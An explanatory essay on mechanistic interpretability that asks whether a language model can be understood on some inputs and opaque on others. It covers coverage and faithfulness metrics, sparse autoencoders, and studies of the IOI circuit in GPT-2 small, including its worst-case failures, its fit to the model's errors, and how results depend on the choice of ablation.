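# Can a Model Be Understood on Some Inputs but Opaque on Others?

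## What it means to understand a model on some inputs

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internals of trained neural networks to explain how they compute their outputs. An explanation, in this sense, is a simpler account of a model's computation that predicts what the model does. It might identify a few dozen components that together produce the right name to finish a sentence, or list the concepts active in the network while it processes a paragraph. Researchers develop every such explanation by running the network on only some inputs, which raises the question of whether people can understand a model on some inputs while it stays opaque on others.

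A model can be understood on some inputs and opaque on others, and we can measure the extent of this by comparing, for each input, what an explanation predicts with what the model does. An explanation may predict the model's behaviour correctly on nearly every sentence of the kind its discoverers studied, but fail on sentences of another kind or on a few of the same kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic explanations. An analysis can identify a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

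### The parts of a model and the tools for explaining them

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and position, for a given input, is called an activation. In each layer, attention heads add information from other positions to the vector, then a multilayer perceptron, a small network, processes each position separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because the layers work by addition, researchers can remove one component's contribution and see what changes.

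A single neuron, one coordinate of such a vector, is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that they take to represent one concept each. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes how this overlap causes interference. If *wᵢ* is the unit-length direction of feature *i* and *xᵢ* its strength, then reading the activation along *wᵢ* gives *xᵢ* plus a term ⟨*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*⟩*xⱼ* for every other active feature *j*. The extra terms stay small when few features are active at once. Because the input determines which terms appear, reading along the same direction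 can be accurate on one sentence and distorted on another. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

To recover features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates each activation using a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation *a* into a long list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder uses *z* to compute an approximation *â*. Training minimises the average of ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where the first term penalises inaccurate approximation and the second penalises the use of many features. The difference *a* − *â* is the reconstruction error. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can approximately replace the layer's computation. Both networks are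 trained to minimise an average over some collection of text, so a concept that is rare in that text has little influence on the dictionary.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. They test this by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with an average, or with its output on another input, and checking whether the behaviour suffers. To test a whole circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure faithfulness, which is how closely what remains reproduces the full model's behaviour. Researchers specify the task with a dataset, and in the practice that Barez and colleagues describe, a circuit counts as a success if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Strictly, then, a circuit for supplying the indirect object of a sentence is a circuit only for the sentences its discoverers wrote.

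### The covered set

Let *M* be the model, *E* the explanation, *d* a measure of the discrepancy between them and *t* a tolerance. The covered set consists of all inputs *x* for which

*d*(*M*(*x*), *E*(*x*)) ≤ *t*,

and the coverage of *E* is the probability that a random input from a distribution *D* falls in this set. Nobody can state a coverage without fixing *d*, *t* and *D*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make much the same point when they argue that one only ever interprets a network at some precision and under some metric of precision. Their definition of faithfulness, too, is relative to a data distribution.

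A common choice for *d* is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. If the model is almost certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.01 means that the explanation gives that token a probability of about 99 percent, and a divergence of 5 means that it gives less than 1 percent.

A different measure of discrepancy can classify the same input differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) scores circuits by a ratio. The researchers changed a prompt, for example from "The books on the table" to "The book on the table", measured how far the circuit's preference between singular and plural verbs shifted, and divided this by the shift in the full model. Unfaithfulness is the distance of the ratio from 1. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, one prompt scored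 as high as 20 while most prompts from the same template scored low. Wu and colleagues trace this mostly to the denominator. If the circuit's shift exceeds the model's by 0.2 and the model's own shift is 0.8, the unfaithfulness is 0.25. With the same excess and a model shift of 0.01, it is 20. Across their prompts, the extreme scores went with model shifts near zero, where the undivided gap tended to be smaller. So an input can lie far outside the covered set under one discrepancy and inside it under another, and readers need to know how a discrepancy was normalized to interpret a report of a large failure.

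*d* can compare outputs alone or intermediate steps as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter, since two different algorithms can agree on every answer in a test set. Most measurements test behavioural faithfulness, and they can mislead even about behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same automated method. In 13 to 24 percent of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL divergence did worse on held-out prompts.

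### Mean, percentile and worst case

Researchers usually condense the discrepancies on many inputs into one number. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats how to aggregate them as a separate choice from which inputs to compare and how to assess the model's response to each. This choice is easy to overlook, and it can hide the inputs that matter here.

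Suppose we test two explanations on 1,000 inputs. Explanation A has a KL divergence of 0.01 on 990 of them and 5 on the other 10. Explanation B has a KL divergence of 0.06 on every input.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 99.5th percentile | 5 | 0.06 |
| Maximum | 5 | 0.06 |
| Coverage at *t* = 0.05 | 99% | 0% |
| Coverage at *t* = 0.1 | 99% | 100% |

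A paper that gave only the mean would present A and B as equally good. A is better by the median, but it is wrong about what the model does on ten inputs, while B is never wrong. Percentiles are equivalent to coverage, since the 99th percentile is at most *t* exactly when coverage at *t* is at least 99 percent. The result therefore also depends on which percentile is reported, and A's 99th percentile is still 0.01 despite the ten failures.

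The mean still limits how many inputs can have a large divergence. KL divergence is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the share of inputs with a divergence above *t* is at most the mean divided by *t*. With a mean of 0.06, at most 6 percent of inputs can have a divergence above 1. This bound holds only for the input distribution used to compute the mean. If A's ten bad inputs came to make up half of what users supply, A's coverage at *t* = 0.1 would fall from 99 to 50 percent, with no change in the model or the explanation. Such a shift is one form of the out-of-distribution problem, in which a model or tool is used on inputs unlike those it was trained or tested on.

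A test set alone cannot establish how badly an explanation fails in the worst case. The maximum in the table is taken over a thousand inputs, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of twenty tokens. If an explanation fails on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs will find no failures about 99 times in 100. Explanation A is good enough for someone who wants to improve a model's typical grammar, but not for someone who wants to rule out a harmful behaviour. Zhao points out that a circuit that accounts for average behaviour may lack a pathway that becomes active only under adversarial or unusual prompts.

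### What "opaque" can mean

People call a model opaque on an input for at least three different reasons, and the remedies differ.

It may be that nobody has found an explanation. That reflects researchers' tools and effort, so we can't conclude anything about the model from it. Zhao points out that when an SAE yields no clean feature for a concept, the model may still have a meaningful internal variable for it, because the researchers may have picked the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset.

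A model can also be opaque on an input because the existing explanation is wrong there, as when the circuit predicts one token and the model produces another. This opacity comes from a poor fit between the explanation and the model. The model may be using a different but equally simple mechanism on that input, in which case a second explanation would remove the opacity.

The remaining possibility is that the computation has no short description, which would be a fact about the model. The standard small example is addition modulo a prime *p*, where the result wraps round to zero at *p* as hours do on a clock. For *p* = 97, one rule generates all 9,409 entries in the full table, and a network that learns the rule has a short explanation. A network can also fit its training examples perfectly by storing each answer separately, as Zhao describes, and a complete account of that network has to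 go through the stored answers more or less one by one. A third network could apply the rule to most pairs and memorise a few hundred exceptions. It would be intelligible on the pairs where it applies the rule and opaque, in the strongest sense, on the exceptions.

It is an open question how common this is in large models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that understanding a set of observations means having a more concise account from which one could reproduce them, and no such account exists for observations with no regularity. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. But the conjecture covers only algorithms that generalise, and they grant that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.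 So even if the conjecture is true, a model's behaviour on some inputs may have no concise explanation.

It is hard to show that a model is inexplicable on some inputs. The length of a description depends on its vocabulary, so a computation that looks like a mess in terms of neurons may have a brief description in terms of features. No general procedure can establish that a shorter description does not exist, because Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, is not computable. A large discrepancy between an explanation and the model shows that the explanation is wrong on those inputs, and a failed search shows only that the search did not find a shorter description. Neither is evidence that the model is inexplicable there, though researchers sometimes write as if it were.

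### Coverage as a measured quantity before circuits

The idea of attaching a domain to an explanation predates the study of circuits in language models. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) described a trade-off between precision and coverage in rules that explain single predictions, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, gave both terms their standard definitions. They criticized linear explanations such as those of LIME, their own earlier method, which gives each word of an input a weight for its influence on the prediction. A reader who learns that "not" pushed the prediction for "This movie is not bad" towards positive may wrongly expect "not" to do the same elsewhere. *Anchors* calls this problem unclear coverage.

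An anchor is an if-then rule that states when it applies. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a distribution *D* of variations on *x*, a rule *A* that holds for *x* has two scores. Precision is the probability that *f* gives a variation the same prediction as *x*, given that the rule holds for that variation. Coverage is the probability that the rule holds for a variation. The algorithm looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision, with high probability, reaches a threshold, which was 95 percent in the experiments. For the film review, the rule is that both "not" and "bad" occur. If either word is missing, the reader knows that the explanation does not apply. The probability that a variation falls in the covered set is the product of the two scores, because that set includes only inputs where the rule applies and is also right.

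A rule that repeats the whole input is always precise enough to be a valid anchor, but it covers almost nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example close to this extreme from census data, where the model put the probability of a high salary at 57 percent and the anchor needed nine conditions. Across three datasets and three types of classifier, the average coverage of a single anchor ranged from 1 to 29 percent of test cases. For one classifier on data about released prisoners, the average was 4.8 percent, but ten anchors that an algorithm chose for their combined coverage applied to about half the cases. A set of local explanations can therefore account for much of a model's behavior if someone selects them for coverage.

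They also tested how explanations with clear coverage affect people's predictions. Twenty-six students predicted the answers of a system that responds to questions about pictures, and could reply "I don't know". For one picture, without any explanation, they made predictions on 40 percent of the questions and were right on 62 percent of those. After a LIME explanation, they made predictions on 72 percent and were right on 58 percent of those. After an anchor, they made predictions on 32 percent and were right on 93 percent of those. LIME's linear explanation led them to predict more often but no more accurately. The study is small, and in one condition, after two explanations on the census data, the LIME users were slightly more accurate than the anchor users. Still, the main result is in the direction one would fear for any explanation that doesn't state which inputs it covers.

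Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, replaced the black box on some of its inputs instead of explaining it. Their hybrid model answers with a rule from a short list if one applies and otherwise passes the input to the black box. A second version uses a linear score with two thresholds and passes on only the inputs that fall between them. Wang and Lin define transparency as the share of data that the interpretable part handles, and plot accuracy against it. On census data, accuracy stayed almost flat up to a transparency of about 50 percent, with only one or two rules. On survey data about young people's exposure to violence, it rose slightly at 80 percent and then dropped fast. On two other datasets, about coupons and police stops, every gain in transparency reduced accuracy. Ferry and Laberge (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, later let users precisely control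 the transparency level.

The sharp drop after 80 percent suggests that the inputs left to the black box are the ones that short rules handle badly, so coverage can be high even when we understand none of the hard cases. A hybrid model at least has a gate that assigns every input to either the rules or the black box. On the inputs assigned to the rules, the rules are the model, so the discrepancy is zero by construction. An anchor's wording includes the condition under which it applies. A circuit or a dictionary of features has neither a gate nor a stated condition, so researchers have to find out by experiment which inputs it covers.

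## Circuits that match the model on average and fail on particular inputs

Many of these experiments test the same circuit in GPT-2 small. It supplies the missing name in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and found that these heads reproduce most of the model's average performance on the task. Later studies examined how well the heads do on individual sentences.

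### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

An attention head computes a query vector at the position where it writes, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can read from. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies. One head can therefore influence another by changing the other head's query, keys or values.

In the example, the circuit's first step happens at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred and where. Induction heads, which attend to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current word, also write this signal.

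At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. They write it into the queries of the name mover heads, also at "to", which then attend less to "John". Name movers copy the names they attend to, so they mostly copy "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by simulating a name mover that attends fully to one name. That name was among the head's five strongest outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

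The circuit also has two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers, which take over when the ordinary ones are missing. When the researchers ablated all the ordinary name movers at once, the preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent. The account is the same whatever John gives and wherever he gives it.

### Scoring a circuit by ablation

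Wang and colleagues scored the circuit in five steps.

1. They wrote reference prompts from the same sentence templates but with three different names, so that no name repeats and no answer is correct.
2. They ran the model on these prompts and averaged each head's output at each position, separately for each template.
3. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. Heads in the circuit ran as usual, and so did all the multilayer perceptrons.
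4. They read off the logits of the two names (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) and subtracted the wrong name's from the right one's.
5. They averaged this logit difference over many prompts and compared it with the full model's average.

The averages in step 2 keep information that is constant across the reference prompts, such as that a name should come next, and remove information that varies, such as which name. The full model had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3 percent of 100,000 prompts. The circuit's mean differed from the model's by 0.46, so Wang and colleagues credited the circuit with 87 percent of the model's performance.

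They also found limits to their account. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether both would degrade alike. Random removals produced small gaps, but a search for the worst case found a set of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original difference. They also inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name on 23 percent of prompts. The inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a behavior the original analysis doesn't address.

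The 87 percent is a ratio of two averages, so a circuit can reach it by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, computed the ratio for each prompt. The middle half of the ratios spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers probably come from dividing by a model difference close to zero, an effect Wu and colleagues later documented. To tell whether a circuit really fails on particular prompts, researchers need a measure of discrepancy that avoids this division.

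### Searching for the worst inputs

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, July 2024) used KL divergence for this purpose and looked at the upper end of its distribution as well as the mean. The paper tested the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model without multilayer perceptrons, predicts which argument a Python function's documentation should describe next. The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94.

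The researchers used resample ablation, which takes replacement values from a single other prompt instead of an average. For each connection outside the circuit, they replaced the signal with the one that connection would have carried on a corrupted prompt. Each measurement therefore needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one. For each task, they drew 1,000 of each and combined them into a million pairs. In an appendix, they repeated the test on a million pairs matched as in the original datasets, where an IOI prompt and its corrupted partner share an object and place.

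| KL divergence | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely mixed pairs: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Freely mixed pairs: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Freely mixed pairs: maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Matched pairs: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Matched pairs: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| Matched pairs: maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

With free mixing, the mean exceeds 5, so the IOI circuit does badly on typical pairs as well as exceptional ones. On matched pairs, the circuit does well on average, with a mean of 0.59, but the worst pair is more than 15 standard deviations above that mean.

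uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free mixing on the ground that the published explanation gives the object and the place no role, so changing them in the ablated parts should do no harm. That makes it a fair test of the explanation as Wang and colleagues worded it, and the explanation fails. But it's a harsher test than the circuit's discoverers used. Some of the divergence may come from combining signals from two unrelated sentences, which never happens when the model runs normally.

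In the worst mixed pair, the clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the corrupted one had Samuel, Adam and Daniel in a garden with a drink. The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". In the worst matched pairs the researchers list, the circuit instead repeats the subject. For example, when Jacob gives a necklace after having fun with Stephen, the model predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob" with great confidence.

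uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that romantic objects recur among the failures, and they suggest that components outside the circuit stay dormant in ordinary contexts and become active when such objects appear. The pattern is real but loose. Of the ten worst mixed pairs, four involve a kiss, two a necklace and four a basketball, and all four kisses come from the same clean sentence about Erica and Justin. When the researchers grouped the whole sample by object, "kiss" and "necklace" still stood out in the highest percentiles, though some other combinations of object and place also did badly. The dataset has only eight objects. Among the ten worst matched pairs, eight involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. In those pairs the ablated components still receive the right object, so the loss of the object word can't be the whole explanation. All ten also share the wording "had a lot of fun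 at", which may matter too, since Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different templates.

A circuit's failure may depend on the corrupted prompt as much as on the clean one. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs had the same corrupted prompt, a function with "file" among its arguments. On those pairs the circuit's output was usually "file", even though the clean prompt contained no such argument.

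The greater-than circuit held up better, and its worst cases have a simple cause. If the model spread its probability evenly over all permitted numbers, it would have five options for 1694 (95 to 99) and 98 for a corrupted year ending in 01. The KL divergence between those two distributions is log(98/5), or about 3.0. For a year ending in 20, it would be log(98/79), or about 0.2. High years should therefore produce the largest divergences, and they did in the mixed pairs. Even in the ten worst of those pairs, the circuit's top answer matched the model's. The large divergences came from spreading probability too widely or too narrowly, whereas for IOI they came from predicting the wrong word.

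### How many samples a percentile needs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many pairs someone must draw to put an upper bound on a percentile. Let *x*ₚ be the true value below which a share *p* of divergences fall. Draw *n* independent pairs, sort their divergences from low to high, and take the one at rank ⌈(*p* + *ε*)*n*⌉, where *ε* is a safety margin. This value can be lower than *x*ₚ only if at least that many draws fell below *x*ₚ. Each draw does so with probability *p*, so the chance that the bound holds is

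*F*(⌈(*p* + *ε*)*n*⌉ − 1; *n*, *p*),

where *F* is the cumulative binomial distribution. For the 99th percentile, with a margin of 0.005 and 95 percent confidence, *n* is 1,049. The bound is then the sixth-largest divergence in the sample. About ten draws should exceed the true percentile, and the bound fails only if five or fewer do.

The formula holds for any distribution of divergences, but the required sample grows quickly for more extreme percentiles. Estimating the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9 percent confidence takes 31,236 draws. No sample size is enough to bound the maximum this way, so sampling can give only limited support to a safety claim. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that when a model has continuous inputs, a circuit that matches it perfectly at the tested points may still differ from it under small perturbations.

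The million mixed pairs aren't independent, because each clean prompt occurs in a thousand of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them conservatively as 1,000 draws, which gives 93 percent confidence for the 99th percentile at the same margin.

### Where the model is wrong

Inputs where the model makes a mistake are a natural place to look for failures of an explanation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1 percent of all the prompts but explain none of the model's errors.

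Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. They gave each task a fixed set of candidate answers, which for IOI was just the two names, and took the candidate with the highest logit as the answer. The circuit agrees with the model on an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. They tested the hand-made IOI circuit and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time when doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three methods selected circuits to match the model's output distribution, so none specifically rewarded correct answers.

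Under mean ablation, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right and on 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. The table gives the percentage agreement on the model's errors for three kinds of ablation. Optimal ablation replaces each ablated component with a constant fitted to keep the circuit's output as close as possible to the full model's.

| IOI circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
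|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, 26 heads | 15.2 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 11.8 | 24.8 | 8.1 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 41.7 | 51.4 | 44.0 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 11.4 | 17.6 | 15.2 |

Under mean ablation, the hand-made circuit reproduced only 15.2 percent of GPT-2 small's errors, while choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced half. The circuit preferred the right name on about 85 percent of the prompts where the model preferred the wrong one. It is a worse explanation of the model because it corrects these errors instead of reproducing them. The same circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 on a normalized version of the usual average.

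The docstring task provides a larger sample of errors, because the model gets 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong, with 14 candidate answers to choose from. Under mean ablation, the hand-made circuit agreed with the model on 77.1 percent of its correct answers and 35.8 percent of its errors. Under resample ablation the gap nearly closed, but mainly because agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2 percent. The exception was the EAP-IG circuit, which agreed on 65.6 percent of correct answers and 69.4 percent of errors under mean ablation. Automated discovery can therefore produce a circuit that matches the model about equally well on both.

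Zhang and colleagues then tested larger models on tasks from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits. They used multiple-choice science questions with three models and subtraction with one. On the harder set of science questions, a circuit with 1 percent of the connections of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, agreed with the full model on 80.3 percent of the questions the model got right and 54.4 percent of those it got wrong. The benchmark's measure of distance between circuit and model was only 0.05 for this model and task, where 0 is perfect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends that measure when the goal is to explain everything a model does on a task, including undesirable behaviour. But the measure compares task scores averaged over prompts, so it can miss lower agreement on the model's errors. It also averages over circuits of every size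 up to the whole model, and very small circuits contribute little to the result.

### Restoring the missing heads

The hand-made IOI circuit might fail to reproduce the model's errors because the errors are noise, or because the circuit lacks components that produce them. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add. Each of the 3,574 possible additions let one head run normally at one kind of position, such as the final word or the first mention of the subject. At each step they used gradients to pick promising candidates, then tested those exactly. Their objective rewarded agreement on errors, penalized each added output, and heavily penalized any loss of agreement on correct answers beyond half a percentage point.

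The search selected 63 additions to the circuit. On 26,000 fresh prompts, including 225 that the model answered incorrectly, agreement with the model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on errors and fell from 99.34 to 98.93 percent on correct answers. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers. Overall agreement therefore rose by only 31 prompts, or 0.12 percentage points, although the larger circuit reproduced most of the errors that the original had missed.

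Two controls suggest that the particular heads matter. Random additions of the same structure brought agreement on errors to between 17 and 41 percent, with a median of 29. Adding a constant to the subject's logit, chosen to lose the same number of correct answers, brought it to only 20 percent. The gain also held under resample ablation, where agreement on errors rose from 40.9 to 60.9 percent and agreement on correct answers rose too. But the loss of correct answers varies, and on another 5,200 prompts it was 0.85 points, above the researchers' limit of half a point. The repair also enlarges the circuit from 26 head-position pairs to 89, and nobody has described what most of the additions do.

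### How the given object changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues traced two ways the added heads produce the 137 newly matched errors. One involves the inhibition heads. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small gives "Courtney" a higher probability. The added heads carry information from the object, "bone", that changes how the inhibition heads process the signal about the repeated name. The inhibition heads then send different queries to the name movers, which attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

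Several interventions support this account. In one, the researchers took the altered inhibition signal from the enlarged circuit and inserted it into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, changing nothing else. The original circuit then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts, so it could already make the error and lacked only the signal that triggers it.

Next, the researchers gave the added heads the content they would have read if the object had been "snack", while the rest of the circuit still processed the original sentence. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers repeated the swap but held the inhibition heads' outputs at their earlier values, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through the inhibition heads, and the remaining 39 corrections came about some other way. The experiment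 doesn't show which difference between "bone" and "snack" matters.

In the other route, five of the restored heads, all in the first layer, alter the representation of the right name. This changes the keys that later heads match their queries against, so name movers retrieve the right name less and negative name movers retrieve it more. Inserting only these altered keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Since 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137, either route alone can produce at least 18 of the errors.

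The 2024 and 2026 studies both provide evidence that information about the object affects the choice of name through components outside the circuit, though the object word has no place in the three-step account of IOI. In the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, the model named the right person and the circuit didn't, whereas in the errors that Zhang and colleagues restored, the model named the wrong person and the original circuit named the right one.

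A third hint comes from a small experiment in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026). On 300 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. In reruns with newly generated prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed at 75 percent or higher. The experiment scored the word the model produced next, so a failure was not necessarily the other person's name. The cause is unknown. An SAE feature for cryptographic keys was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes, but removing it did not help.

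### Small margins and rare errors

Small margins, rather than missing components, might explain why a circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors. If the model's logit for the wrong name is only slightly higher than for the right one, a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer that the model had given by nearly the same margin, to within 0.1 in logits. On these matched prompts, the hand-made IOI circuit under mean ablation agreed with the model on 94.9 percent of correct answers and 14.8 percent of errors, almost the same gap as before matching. Small margins explain more of the gap for the EAP-IG circuit, where matching shrank it from 57 to 40 points.

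On the science questions, margins explain much, and sometimes all, of the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2 percent of the connections in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the full model on 80.0 percent of correct answers overall, but on only 46.7 percent of those with matched margins, which is below the 54.9 percent for errors. For Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at several circuit sizes. The evidence that circuits neglect errors is therefore much stronger for IOI than for multiple-choice questions. The subtraction results are inconclusive because only 20 of the 56 errors had a match.

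Circuits might also fail to reproduce the model's errors because errors are rare in the data used to find the circuits. The discovery data for IOI contained 135 errors among 13,000 prompts, too few to influence an average much. But errors made up 38 percent of the discovery data for Gemma on the harder science questions, and the gap between agreement on errors and agreement on correct answers persisted there at most circuit sizes. Zhang and colleagues also reran ACDC on IOI with errors carrying half the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. At the natural error rate, this change loses agreement on about thirty correct answers for every error gained. Rarity therefore explains only part of the gap.

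Some of the other attempted remedies reproduce more of the model's errors without explaining them. For a circuit in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, adding a fitted, fixed correction to each answer's logit raised agreement on errors from 38.5 to 62.8 percent and also improved agreement on correct answers. But the correction doesn't describe anything inside the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider reproducing errors a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

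### The choice of ablation

Every number in these studies depends on how the researchers removed the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, which replacement values to use, and at which word positions. When they rescored the IOI circuit under several combinations, its original score of 87 percent rose well above 100 percent under some and fell below 0 under others. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the scores, while using resampled values instead of averages, or ablating at every position, lowered them.

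Different ablations can also require different circuits. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a known program instead of training. One of these models has a connection that carries only the position of each word. Replacing its signal with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must include the connection. If the signal is instead replaced with the one from another prompt, the information is kept, because positions are the same in every prompt, and the circuit can leave the connection out. Each circuit is correct for its own ablation, so *E*, in the notation of the previous section, is the circuit together with a replacement rule. A coverage figure for the circuit alone has no meaning.

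Resample ablation may insert wrong information as well as remove the right information. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was about 33 percent, the level of guessing. With resample ablation it was 0, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from another sport and the model gave that athlete's sport. The same thing happened when the docstring circuit answered "file".

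*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation by arguing that patching between paired prompts misses any component whose activation varies across pairs but not within a pair. In the matched IOI pairs, the object is the same within each pair, so the ablated heads still supply the right object and a test can't easily detect that the circuit needs that information. This may partly explain why the IOI circuit's mean divergence is 0.59 with matched pairs and 5.15 with mixed ones.

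A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on which connections count as part of it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring circuits for copying a sequence of words. One keeps only the connections that the discovery method selected, and the other keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Keeping the extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

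This objection affects the size of Zhang and colleagues' IOI result but not its direction. All four circuits agreed with the model less often on errors than on correct answers under all three ablations, with gaps from 46 to 92 points. For the hand-made circuit, agreement on errors ranged from 10 percent under optimal ablation to 41 percent under resampling. The higher figure isn't necessarily better, because resampling also lowered the circuit's agreement on correct answers to 91.2 percent, and a circuit that answers more erratically will match more errors by chance when there are only two names to choose from.

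## One task handled by different mechanisms on different inputs

People treat "12 + 7" and "481,203 + 95" as the same task because one written method solves both. But training rewards a network only for predicting the right token, so the network can learn one mechanism for short sums and another for long ones. An explanation of the first mechanism could then be fully correct but cover only the short sums.

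The usual way of finding circuits can hide the fact that a model uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Methods such as EAP-IG score every connection on each prompt, average the scores over a dataset and keep the connections that score highest. They return one circuit whether or not the prompts share a mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when they don't by mixing addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which Llama 3.1 8B reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then completes a phrase such as "Box D contains the". A circuit's score is 1 if it matches the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything ablated.

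| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

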